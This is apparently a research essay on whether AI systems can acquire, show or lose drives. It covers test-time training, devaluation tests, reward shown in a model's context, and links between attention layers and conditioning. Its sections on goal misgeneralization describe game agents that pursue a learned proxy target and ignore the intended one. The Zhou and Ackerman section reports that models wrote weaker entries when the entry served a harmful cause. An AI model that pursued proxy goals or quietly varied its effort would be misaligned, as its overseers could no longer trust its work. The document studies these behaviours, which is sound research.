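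Self-certainty depends on nothing outside the network, unlike the pleasure a rat takes in sugar, which depends on there being sugar in its mouth. This weakens the comparison with an animal's reward, even though self-certainty may seem closer to one than a trainer's score does because it arises inside the system. *No Free Lunch* adds that methods of this kind are not strictly reinforcement learning in the traditional sense.

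### A measured outcome as reward

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, combine live learning with a reward that does depend on an outcome. They gave the open model gpt-oss-120b a single difficult problem and trained it on its own attempts. In one case, the model had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the reward was 1 divided by the program's running time. It made 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds. After each round, the researchers updated a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to the network. The best program ran in 1,161 microseconds on an Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

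They also let the unchanged model make the same total number of attempts, 25,600, to separate learning from luck. A study of drives would need the same comparison. But they wanted one record-breaking solution and gave extra weight to the best attempts, so the trained model could do poorly on average and still succeed. Someone studying drives would keep the trained model and discard the solution. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) moves even further from what such a study would need by training only a small model that suggests ideas, while a separate model writes the solutions. It would be hard to say which model had acquired a drive.

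Researchers can stop giving a reward like this. The effect depends on the update rule and may have little in common with extinction in an animal. If the baseline is the group's average reward and every attempt in the group receives 0, then (reward − baseline) is 0 and the behaviour doesn't change. With a baseline fixed at 50, as in the first section's example, the same zeros would make the behaviour less likely.

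Yuksekgonul and colleagues' rule also contains a penalty for moving away from the original model. If every attempt earned the same reward, only the penalty would remain, and it would gradually push the model back to its earlier behaviour. That would look like extinction, but it would happen just as readily if the reward were always high. A researcher would therefore need to run the test both with no reward and with the same high reward for every attempt before concluding that the model had responded to the loss of reward.

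### Models that write their own training data

Self-adapting language models produce their own fine-tuning data. Saka cites one such system, SEAL, and tests a related method. The model first plays a guessing game with 24 possible rules about sets of three numbers. It asks yes-or-no questions, chosen to eliminate as many rules as possible, until one rule has a probability above 0.9 or it has asked 30 questions. With that rule in its prompt, the model labels a new set of examples. Training then adjusts an adapter until the model gives the same labels without the rule in its prompt.

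Over 100 games, two models trained this way scored 0.83 and 0.88, compared with 0.84 and 0.88 when they could read the rule. Their scores on a test of school mathematics did not change. Training directly on sentences that stated facts worked much worse. The model recalled 30% of the facts in conversation, compared with 80% when they were in its context, and its mathematics score fell by at least 36 points.

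Training can turn something a model worked out in one context into a lasting disposition. A researcher could try this with a preference by letting it form in context, then training the model to make the same choices without that context. But the training data would contain only the choices, so a preference for a reward would produce the same data as a habit of picking the same symbol. Researchers could add reward by scoring each batch of self-written data by how well the model did after training on it, but they would then be rewarding the model for writing useful training data.

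*Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) uses automatically generated tasks, such as predicting what a program will print, and checks the answers by running the program. It measures acquisition, transfer and retention separately over successive rounds of training. The paper is about skills, but the same division would suit a study of drives. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a stream of situations while the agents were in use. On an adversarial task, updating the weights led to less forgetting and better performance on later situations than in-context learning did.

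Forgetting could easily be mistaken for extinction. If a preference weakens during further training, the cause may be the end of its reward or interference from new material. Javed told Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on a single example damages what it already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training a copy on the same new material while still rewarding the preference would help separate the two causes.

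### Comparing the methods

| Method | What changes | What counts as reward | How long the change lasts | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the context | Activity | A score the model can read | Until someone clears the context | Acquisition, strengthening and extinction within one context |
| Test-time training on text | Some MLP weights | Nothing | Usually until the next text | Effects of reading and repetition |
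| Memory layers such as Titans | The memory's weights | Nothing | Usually one sequence | Formation and fading of associations |
| Majority vote | The model's weights | Agreement with the most common answer | Until someone restores or retrains the weights | Strengthening of answers that are already common |
| Self-certainty | The model's weights | Confidence | The same | Strengthening of confident answers |
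| Training on a measured outcome | An adapter | The outcome | As long as the adapter stays in place | All three, with controls for the update rule |
| Self-written training data | An adapter or some MLP weights | Nothing, unless researchers add a score | As long as the new weights stay in place | Whether a disposition outlasts its context |
| Continual fine-tuning | Some or all weights | Whatever researchers choose | Until later training changes it | All three, with controls for forgetting |

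### Saved copies as controls

These experiments can be treated as studying one subject even though training changes the model's weights. An animal's brain also changes as it learns, and nobody concludes that a different rat took the second test. Anyone who identifies a model with its weights can object that the networks before and after training are two subjects, so finding a drive only in the later one is like finding that two animals want different things. The important question is whether the reward caused the change, and answering it requires a copy of the model from before the training.

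Researchers can run better controls with saved copies of a model than with animals. Fresno and colleagues had to compare groups of rats that differed in many ways, including how their surgery had turned out. A researcher can reward one copy of a model for its choices, give a second the same rewards regardless of its choices (a yoked control), and leave a third alone. If the first develops a preference, the researcher can repeat the experiment from the original model.

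Saved copies also let a researcher test for savings (faster relearning of something that was extinguished), which clearing the context prevents. The researcher would train a preference into one copy, extinguish it, and then train the same preference into both that copy and one that had never had it. If the first copy learned faster, that would suggest extinction had left some trace of the preference in the weights.

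All copies of a model share the same history up to the point of copying. Testing a hundred copies can show very precisely how that model responds to reward, but it is closer to testing one rat a hundred times than to testing a hundred rats. To find out whether language models in general acquire drives this way, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on models trained separately from the beginning.

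## Whether a frozen network shows a drive or only a habit

To show that training gave a model a drive, or removed one, researchers need a test that distinguishes a drive from a habit. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a devaluation test for animals that suggests a standard for frozen networks too. If a network has a drive, its behaviour should change in the right direction when an outcome's worth changes, even though the cue for the behaviour stays the same.

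### A network that takes its needs as input

*Neural Networks With Motivation* (Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that meets this standard. It controls an agent on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms that offer water, food, sleep and play. The agent has a separate need for each, which drops to 0 when satisfied and then grows by 1 at every step up to a fixed cap. The reward for being in a room equals the current need, so an agent that left the food room nine steps ago gets a reward of 9 for returning. The network receives the agent's position and its four needs, and learns by Q-learning to estimate the value of each move.

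The best strategy depends on the cap:

| Strategy | Reward per step, cap of 1 | Cap of 10 | Cap of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in one room | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hop between two rooms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tour all four, three steps in each | 0.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Tour all four, with two extra steps in one | 0.64 | 3.14 | 3.36 |

Shuvaev and colleagues trained one network on caps from 1 to 10, giving it the cap as an extra input. After training, it kept to two rooms when the cap was 3 or lower and toured all four when it was 4 or higher. When the cap changed, it switched strategies immediately, with no change to its weights. They then gave it a cap of 15, outside the training range, and it toured the rooms with two extra steps in one of them. That strategy would have been worse than the ordinary tour at a cap of 10, so the network was not just reusing what worked at the highest cap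 in its training.

This frozen network has a working equivalent of hunger, because on the same square it moves differently depending on what it needs. The needs had to be among its inputs. When Shuvaev and colleagues let them affect the reward but hid them from the network, only one of 41 networks learned to tour the rooms, and 13 did worse than an agent moving at random. In another task, the agent travelled between ten cities and needed to visit three of them. It took the shortest route in 82% of tests without being told which city to visit next.

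A sceptic could still describe the network as a large collection of habits, each triggered by a square and a level of need. The new cap counts against this, but it is only one new value on a scale already used in training. The rats that suddenly approached the salt lever did something harder, because their experience of the salt it signalled had always been bad. The designers also chose the agent's needs and built them into its reward, so the experiment shows that a frozen network can express a drive, but not that ordinary training produces one.

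### Game agents that pursued the wrong target

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that had no input for needs. In the game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze also went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

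These networks kept no memory between steps and did not train on the test levels, so no reward sustained their behaviour. A target learned in training can evidently keep guiding skilled behaviour without reward, but it is less clear that the agents wanted to reach it. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of CoinRun passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The part of the system that had estimated future reward during training gave its highest value just before the wall. An agent that wanted to be in the place it had learned to value would have stopped there, so its movement to the right looks more like a habit than the pursuit of an outcome.

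Another of their games came closer to devaluation. The agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with one. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. We can't tell whether it had a habit of collecting keys or had come to want them for their own sake, because nothing in the experiment changed how much a key was worth to the agent itself.

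Small differences in training can determine which target an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a follow-up by another group, reports that agents could find coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over its last fifth.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the maze networks. It was trained with cheese in a region of 25 squares in the top right corner, and in new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found 11 channels, or maps of activity, about halfway through the network that tracked where the cheese was. When they raised one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, the agent often went to the matching place in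 the maze and ignored the real cheese. They couldn't steer it to every location this way, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways they had not found.

The edit rules out a fixed route as the explanation, because the agent went where the network represented the cheese as being. The agent therefore meets one half of the definition of a drive, which is responding to changes in an outcome's availability. Testing the other half would require making the cheese less attractive while the network still represented its location. Mini and colleagues found a change in activity that made the agent less likely to seek cheese, but it often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. The change probably hid the cheese from the network rather than making it less attractive.

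Other artificial agents can take up a new goal without retraining. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) describes agents that had learned a habit of leaving by the left or right exit at random. When given a goal that had played no part in their training, they planned how to reach it without reward and succeeded in at least 97% of trials. But the researchers supplied the goal, so the agents showed flexible control without any drive of their own. A language model in a grid world also showed some flexibility in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). It coped with layout changes that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant objects that resembled goals affected its behaviour.

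### Reported motivation and behaviour

*Motivation in Large Language Models*, published in March 2026, gave 1,305 small tasks to five models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers measured motivation in four ways:

- **Report.** The model rated its motivation for each task from 0 to 100.
- **Choice.** In a separate session, it saw two tasks and chose one to carry out. The researchers stopped it once it had chosen.
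- **Performance.** GPT-4o, itself one of the five models, scored the finished work on seven qualities.
- **Effort.** One of those scores was for effort and engagement, and the researchers also counted the tokens in each answer.

The models' reports were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.88 between ratings of the same task on two occasions. The models rated explaining code much higher than counting to a billion, and they rated the tasks they chose about 12 points higher, on average, than the ones they turned down. Ratings given before a task correlated with performance (0.33), effort (0.31) and length (0.18). Ratings given afterwards correlated more strongly with all three (0.41, 0.44 and 0.30), perhaps because its own answer was then part of the model's input.

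These correlations could reflect the tasks alone, because a dull task may also be one that models do badly. The researchers therefore also added a sentence to one of the two tasks, which comes closer to changing an outcome's worth while the cue stays the same:

| Added sentence | How often models chose that task | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% to 51% |
| A $1,000 reward for success | 81% | 68% to 95% |
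| A threat of punishment | 62% | 43% to 79% |
| The effort will make no difference | 13% | 1% to 25% |

The models chose differently when the stakes changed, so they weren't responding only to the type of task. But obedience to the prompt explains the changes at least as well as motivation does. The sentence about futility ended by telling the model that there was "no point in trying hard", so a model that then avoids the task or writes less may be doing as it was told. The study also doesn't show that a model values $1,000, whereas Fresno and colleagues checked which food their rats wanted. Encouraging sentences raised reported motivation but had mixed effects on effort and performance.

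The models' reports may also describe someone else's motivation. The researchers asked 162 people how motivated a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of a person and at 0.39 with what they expected of an AI system. Models also gave high motivation ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, which a language model can't do. Those ratings probably come from text about people.

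*The Missing Drive*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, looks for mechanisms that serve the function of intrinsic motivation in creative work, which lets it avoid the question of what models feel. It proposes five: a persona or instruction that supplies creative intent, structured methods that supply persistence, discussion between several models, training that rewards creativity, and freedom from the pressure of training on human approval. It offers experimental evidence for three of the five. The first three in the list come from whoever sets up the task, so they may make a model more creative without showing that it has any drive to create.

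### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran the closest thing yet to a devaluation test on language models. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies, and estimated each model's ranking. The rankings predicted about 94% of further choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. Zhou and Ackerman told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The prompts came in pairs with the same task but different outcomes, one from the top third of that model's ranking and one from the bottom third.

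Judges who couldn't see the promised outcomes preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Promising a preferred outcome worked no better than promising nothing. Adding a plea to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, which shows that the models were capable of better work. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2% of the time.

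These models worked harder when told to, but not when success would bring about something they had ranked highly. This strongly suggests that encouraging prompts work because the models obey them. It is weaker evidence that the models have no drives. A person might rank one charity above another and still write an equally good essay for either, and the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. A better incentive might be something that affects the model's own work, such as being spared a tedious task.

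Outcomes did matter when they were harmful. An entry written to win funding for a harmful cause beat one written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. This result is consistent with an aversion to harm, but Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the wording itself may have triggered a habit of holding back.

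### Changing a preference inside the network

Researchers can also change the network's activity without changing the prompt. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000 and gave each task a score based on those choices. They found a pattern of activity, the preference vector, that predicted the scores of new tasks (a correlation of about 0.87). They then added this pattern while the network processed the words of one task and subtracted it for the other. Depending on the direction and strength of the change, the model chose a given task from 1% to 99% of the time. A random pattern of the same size had no effect.

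The prompt's wording was identical throughout, so the cue stayed constant. Gilg and colleagues have some evidence that the vector represents a task's worth rather than just acting as a signal to pick that task. It distinguished true statements from false ones, even when the model had nothing to choose between. It also responded when they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example from being fascinated by talks on AI to finding them dull. In 36 of 40 such comparisons on Gemma, the task that matched the changed interest showed the largest shift among the 50 tasks.

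The steering is hard to explain as obedience to a persona prompt, because the researchers could still make Gemma choose harmless tasks by adding the vector to them, even when the prompt told it to play an evil character. They accept that another form of instruction following, or a task's prominence in the context, could be involved. The steering had no comparable effect on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, so it may not work the same way in other models.

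Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found something similar in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived patterns of activity for 171 emotion words from short stories, then had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" pattern to an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with another would then win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the patterns associated with preferred activities also tended to raise an activity's rating when added (a correlation of 0.85).

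The researchers did not find a lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The patterns reflect whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, although the model can still use earlier ones. A drive has to last, so these patterns are poor candidates for one. However, a preference that affects every new conversation could still be stored in the weights.

### Habit, role-play and obedience

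Role-play is the hardest alternative to rule out. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people like, and it can produce a character's choices without having preferences of its own. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, raises this problem for Sofroniew and colleagues' study and two others that look for functional valence, meaning states that function as good or bad feelings whether or not they are conscious. In one of them, researchers put pairs of conversations into a model's context as if it had taken part in them, then asked the model which had made it happier. A model could answer by working out how someone in that position would feel. Williams also notes that Claude appeared to use the same emotion patterns for itself, for users and for characters in stories.

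The experiments differ in which explanations they count against:

| Study | Fixed habit | Role-play | Obedience to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuvaev and colleagues | Mostly ruled out | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Langosco and colleagues | Still possible | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Mini and colleagues | Fixed route ruled out | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| *Motivation in Large Language Models* | Less likely | Still possible | Still possible |
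| Zhou and Ackerman | Still possible | Still possible | More likely |
| Gilg and colleagues | Less likely | Still possible | Less likely |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Less likely | Still possible | Less likely |

A model may be playing a role and still have a drive. If a developer has trained a character into the weights, and that character keeps pursuing an outcome across conversations and adjusts when the outcome's value changes, then the character has a drive by definition. Gilg and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since several personas shared part of the same preference vector. But the evil persona reversed many of the default assistant's preferences, and a preference that one paragraph describing a persona can reverse is not very lasting. Researchers should say whether they are attributing a drive to the network or to a particular character.

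### A devaluation test for a language model

None of these studies taught a language model that an action leads to an outcome, changed the worth of the outcome and then offered the action again. Gilg and Sofroniew named the tasks or activities in the prompt and changed the model's activity on those very words, which is like making the lever itself more attractive. A fuller test could go as follows:

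1. Find two tasks that the model likes about equally, such as writing crossword clues and writing metaphors.
2. Train it to expect clues after choosing one meaningless symbol and metaphors after choosing another, then freeze the weights.
3. Make clues less attractive without mentioning the symbols, for instance by subtracting the preference vector while the model reads a description of clue-writing.
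4. Offer the two symbols in the same words as before, with neither task to follow.
5. Repeat the test in a fresh context with metaphors as the less attractive task.

Once a task has lost its appeal, a model with a drive should avoid that task's symbol from its first choice onward, while a model with only a habit would choose as it did before. The test would not tell the model what to prefer or include a story about a bored writer, so the model would have no instruction to follow and no role to play.

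If the model's choices didn't change, the researchers would need to find out why. They could ask it to choose directly between clues and metaphors to check whether clues had lost their appeal, and ask it which symbol led to which task. Some of Fresno and colleagues' rats still preferred one food but couldn't use that preference to choose a lever, and a language model could fail in the same way.

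## Whether reward in the context strengthens or extinguishes behaviour

A language model that can see its earlier attempts and their scores often does better on its next attempt. The scores may cause this improvement, or seeing the attempts alone may be enough. If the scores have no effect, the model is not responding to reward in its context, and rewarding it there would reveal little about how drives form or fade.

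### The same attempts with different rewards

Kwon and colleagues changed the rewards that appeared beside a model's past attempts. In one set-up, Qwen-3.5-9B began each task with no record of earlier attempts, and the researchers added each attempt and its reward to the record before the model tried again. The model made 50 attempts at each of 80 short programming problems, 40 from HumanEval+ and 40 from MBPP+. The reward was the share of tests that its program passed, and the prompt showed at most ten past programs, picked at random. The model also made ten attempts at each of 40 tasks in ScienceWorld, the simulated science experiments that Song and colleagues had used.

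The researchers ran four versions:

- **True.** Each attempt appeared with the reward it had earned.
- **Flipped.** Good and bad rewards changed places, so a program that passed 90% of its tests appeared with a reward of 0.1.
- **Random.** Each attempt appeared with a reward drawn at random from those that had occurred.
- **Removed.** The attempts appeared without rewards.

The model did better on all three benchmarks with true rewards than with no memory, and it improved nearly as much with flipped, random or missing rewards. Flipped rewards lowered its programming scores slightly. A model that learned mainly from reward should have done worse with flipped rewards than with no memory, because flipping gave its worst programs the highest rewards.

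The final scores don't rule out a modest effect. On HumanEval+, scores were 0.037 higher with true rewards than with missing rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.056 to 0.130. The other comparisons of true rewards with random or missing ones were also inconclusive. Kwon and colleagues consider even the upper ends of these intervals small, but a 13-percentage-point increase in tests passed would be useful.

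Another drawback of a growing memory is that rewards can influence what the model writes next, so the four versions soon contain different attempts. In a second set-up, the researchers therefore kept the memory fixed. They collected five attempts at each problem and showed the same five every time, changing only the rewards. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming benchmark, giving 360 model-problem pairs. A pair counted as sensitive to reward if the model did better with true rewards than with no memory, and also better than with either random or flipped rewards.

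| Model | Problems where memory with true rewards helped, out of 60 | Problems sensitive to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 10 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 19 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 32 | 4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 37 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 2 |
| All six | 147 of 360 | 14 of 360 |

Only 14 pairs (3.9%) were sensitive to reward, but this count probably understates the importance of reward. If rewards made no difference and there were no ties, true rewards would still beat both alternatives by chance in about a third of the 147 pairs where memory helped, or 49 pairs. Ties were presumably common, since true rewards can't improve the results of a model that already solves a problem every time, and the researchers counted ties as insensitive.

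### How often a model repeats itself

A more direct test is whether pairing an attempt with a reward makes the model more likely to repeat it. Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten past programs for each problem and had it write 500 new ones in each condition. They counted a new program as a repeat if its code had the same structure as an old one. With no memory, 16.3% of the new programs happened to match one of the ten. When the model could see the ten programs without any rewards, 34.3% did.

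They also measured how much more probable an attempt became when it was in view:

effect of showing = log p(attempt, with it in memory) − log p(attempt, with it left out)

This figure is an average per token. It was 0.416 for the worst attempt in the memory, so each token became about e^0.416 = 1.5 times as likely.

| What the model saw | Worst attempt: effect of showing | Worst attempt: repeats | Best attempt: effect of showing | Best attempt: repeats |
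|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 0.7% | – | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 3.1% | 0.162 | 1.8% |
| True rewards | 0.360 | 2.5% | 0.173 | 3.0% |
| That attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 3.0% | 0.145 | 1.6% |

As reinforcement learning would predict, a low reward always made the worst attempt less likely and a high reward always made it more likely. But the largest shift from a reward was 0.058 (from 0.416 to 0.474), about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt at all. Even when the model saw its worst program with the true low reward, it repeated the program more than three times as often as it would have written it with no memory.

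The 14% figure compares a reward with no reward, but an experimenter would more often compare a high reward with a low one. For the worst attempt, that difference is 0.474 − 0.360 = 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt. For the best attempt, the reward added more than the showing did. Showing the attempt raised the rate of repeats from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding its reward raised the rate to 3.0%. Rates this low are unreliable, however. For the best attempt with a flipped reward, the main text gives 1.6% and the appendix gives 2.4%. Reward probably strengthens behaviour in this model, but only a little.

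An attempt's position in the memory and the number of times it appeared affected whether the model repeated it more than its reward did. The model repeated the best attempt 13.2% of the time when it came last in the memory, and 22.8% of the time when the researchers added five more copies of it. This would make it harder to build up a preference inside one context. If points led a model to choose sorting words a few more times, the record of those extra choices would make further sorting more likely, even if the points then stopped. As with test-time training, a copy of the model with the same choices but no points would separate the effect of the points from the effect of repetition.

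Failure did little to discourage repetition. When the researchers set all ten rewards to 0, about 27% of new programs still matched an old one, compared with 30.5% under true rewards. Telling the model not to imitate its failures left the rate at about 30%. With every reward set to 0, the effect of showing the worst attempt also rose back to 0.407, almost what it was without rewards. A low reward may discourage the model from repeating an attempt only when other attempts have earned more. Similarly, equal rewards change nothing in a policy-gradient update that uses the group's average as its baseline.

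This was not a test of extinction, because those programs appeared as failures from the start and had no earlier reward to lose.

Damaging the programs in the context barely lowered the model's reward. In a test with ten fixed attempts per problem, the average reward on MBPP+ was 0.245 with the model's own past programs in the context, 0.243 after the researchers shuffled the programs' lines, and 0.242 after they inserted a random token that broke the code. It fell to 0.122 when the programs came from a different problem. The model seems to have learned what an answer to the problem looks like, but not which answers had succeeded.

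### Why another experiment found that rewards matter

Song and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their benchmarks also included ScienceWorld, but performance fell when they replaced every reward with 0. Several differences between the two groups' methods might explain the disagreement.

Model size may be the most obvious explanation for the studies' different results. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini on ScienceWorld, while Kwon and colleagues used models with eight or nine billion weights. But in the fixed-memory test, the larger and newer models were hardly more sensitive to reward than the small ones, though they benefited from memory far more often. Size could still matter in very large models, which Kwon and colleagues did not test.

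A lack of instructions is a less likely explanation for why false rewards did the model little harm. In their ScienceWorld prompt, Kwon and colleagues told the model to imitate behaviour that had scored well and avoid behaviour that had scored badly.

The number of attempts in the context may have mattered more. Song and colleagues kept as many as the context could hold, and their models did worse with only the last three. Kwon and colleagues showed their models ten at most. Laskin and colleagues' transformer also needed a long record before it could learn, although, unlike the models in the other two studies, it had been trained on records of learning.

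The groups also removed different information. In ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues put a reward after each action. In one of their sample records, the model earned 3 points for going to the bathroom, 66 for focusing on the water and 2 for turning on the stove, while most other actions earned nothing. Replacing those numbers with zeros hid which steps had earned points. Kwon and colleagues gave one total for each attempt, so the model lost less information when the total was wrong. The form of the reward also mattered. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with four labels from "failure" to "success", flipping the labels did lower the model's ScienceWorld scores.

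Song and colleagues' main comparison used the best score a model had reached so far, whereas Kwon and colleagues used the score of the current attempt. The best score so far favours variety, because one lucky attempt counts from then on. A change that made a model repeat itself would lower this measure even if its average score stayed the same.

Reasoning before answering may help a model use its rewards. When Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a short thought first, it repeated its best program 5.7% of the time and its worst 1.3%. Without the thought, the figures were 3.0% and 2.5%. Kwon and colleagues did not test this with flipped rewards, so the model may have spotted the bad program by reading the code. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, but it was sensitive to reward on only two of 60 problems.

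This suggests that models use a reward when it contains information they cannot work out from the attempts. A model can often judge a program by reading it, so the program's score adds little. The score adds much more when the model has to reconstruct the abstract of a paper it has never seen. Song and colleagues found their best evidence of learning from reward on that task, but they did not try it with false scores, so this explanation remains a guess.

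Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to learn from reward on slot-machine tasks, and its performance fell to chance when they removed the rewards. A network's activity can therefore depend heavily on reward even when its weights are frozen, but a general language model may not have acquired much of this ability to learn from reward.

### Keys as cues and values as outcomes

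The way attention stores information helps show whether a response can also fade in the context. For each item in the context, an attention layer computes a key and stores a value with it. For each later item, the layer compares that item's query with the stored keys and returns a mixture of the values whose keys match.

Qiao treats this as a form of classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as food. The key is the cue, the value is the outcome, and the query is the cue as it appears at test. The match is closest in linear attention, a cheaper variant that condenses everything it has read into one table of numbers, S. Plain linear attention adds each new pair to the table:

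S ← S + kᵀv

Here k is the key and v is the value. A layer called DeltaNet first works out what the table already predicts for that key, kS, and stores only a correction:

S ← S + β kᵀ(v − kS)

This is the delta rule, and β is its learning rate. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for conditioning in animals:

ΔV = αβ xᵀ(λ − xV)

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, x describes which cues are present, V holds the strength of each cue's link to the outcome, and λ is the size of the outcome. α is how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the outcome. Replacing x with k, V with S, λ with v and αβ with a single rate gives the DeltaNet update. Both rules base each update on the difference between what happened and what the cues predicted.

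With a single cue, the rule becomes V ← V + β(λ − V). The frozen agent with the disconnected button followed this rule with β = 0.5.

Suppose a tone fully predicts food, so V = 1, and the learning rate is 0.25. If the food stops, λ is 0 and each trial changes V to V + 0.25 × (0 − V) = 0.75V. The response falls to 0.75 after one trial, 0.56 after two and 0.24 after five. After ten, it is 0.75^10 = 0.056, or about 6% of its starting value.

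Other ways of storing the pairs give different results after ten rewarded and ten unrewarded trials:

| Rule | Effect of an unrewarded trial | Response left after ten |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, rate 0.25 | Removes a quarter of what is left | 6% |
| Plain linear attention | Adds zero | 100% |
| Linear attention that fades by 2% a step | Weakens every link, whatever the cue | 82% |
| An equal average of all 20 trials | Dilutes the rewarded trials | 50% |

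Plain linear attention cannot extinguish a response, because it has no error to correct. If stored associations fade, the response weakens, but it would weaken just as much if the animal were hearing a different tone. Only the delta rule weakens the link between the tone and the outcome specifically because the outcome no longer follows the tone.

The delta rule also predicts blocking. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food and a tone then sounds along with the light, the animal learns little about the tone because it already expects the food. In the simplest case, where the cues don't overlap, p earlier trials with the light reduce what the tone gains by a fraction 1 − (1 − β)^p. With a learning rate β of 0.25, ten trials would reduce it by 94%. If a prompt already predicted the reward, a researcher who added a new symbol to it might likewise see little learning about the symbol,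 at least in layers of this kind.

### Extinction and renewal in trained layers

These results follow from the equations alone. A trained network also learns its own keys, values and rates, so it may behave differently. Qiao trained small networks of one or two attention layers to recall which outcome had been paired with which cue, then tested them on conditioning procedures that had not appeared in training. In the extinction test for single-layer networks, a cue was paired with its outcome eight times and then presented alone eight times. In a separate test, the cue was paired with one outcome five times and then with a different one five times.

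| Layer | Response lost in extinction | First outcome's share left after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| Plain linear attention | 0.3% | 68.9% |
| Standard attention | 94.2% | 67.6% |

DeltaNet's response fell by 13.9% after unrewarded trials, far less than its equation suggests. It also fell by 9.3% when unrelated pairs replaced those trials, so much of the 13.9% may be ordinary interference. But some of the loss was specific to the cue. In a test with two cues, the response fell by 10.5% for the cue that had stopped predicting its outcome and by 1.6% for the other.

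The strong extinction in standard attention depended on how Qiao represented the cues. In the networks that lost about 94%, each cue used its own small set of input features. In networks trained and tested with cues that spread across all the features, standard attention lost only 3% to 5%. Since words share many features, the 94% figure doesn't show that a language model will readily extinguish a response in its context.

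Standard attention also blends old and new outcomes, whereas DeltaNet overwrites the old ones. All the earlier pairings stay in the context, so the layer can still draw on them after the outcome changes. Qwen-3.5-9B may have kept repeating failed programs for a similar reason, since they were still in the context to copy. If an experiment switched which choice earned points, a model with standard attention might follow a mixture of the old and new arrangements for some time.

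In the renewal test, the two settings were markers in the context, one present during the pairings and the other during extinction. An extinguished response could return with the first marker simply because that marker had itself become linked to the outcome. To allow for this, Qiao tested a new cue with each marker and subtracted its response:

renewal = (old cue − new cue, first marker) − (old cue − new cue, second marker)

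After this subtraction, standard attention showed renewal of 39% to 44%, while 18 of the 21 networks with error-correcting layers showed none. Qiao infers from this that error-correcting layers erase a link, whereas standard attention only suppresses it. But the three networks with error-correcting layers that did show renewal, at 15%, 62% and 86%, had extinguished the response most strongly. The other 18 may have shown no renewal because they had so little extinction to undo.

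Qiao's equations support erasure more clearly. After extinction under the delta rule, one new pairing restored 1.06 times as much response as it would have produced for a fresh cue, so the earlier learning barely sped up relearning.

Two-layer DeltaNets seemed to regain about 8% of their response after a delay, but the effect nearly vanished when Qiao kept the test within the sequence lengths used in training and subtracted the response to a cue the network had never seen. A similar study of a language model would need as a control a choice that had never been rewarded, to measure how much the model's behaviour drifts regardless of past reward.

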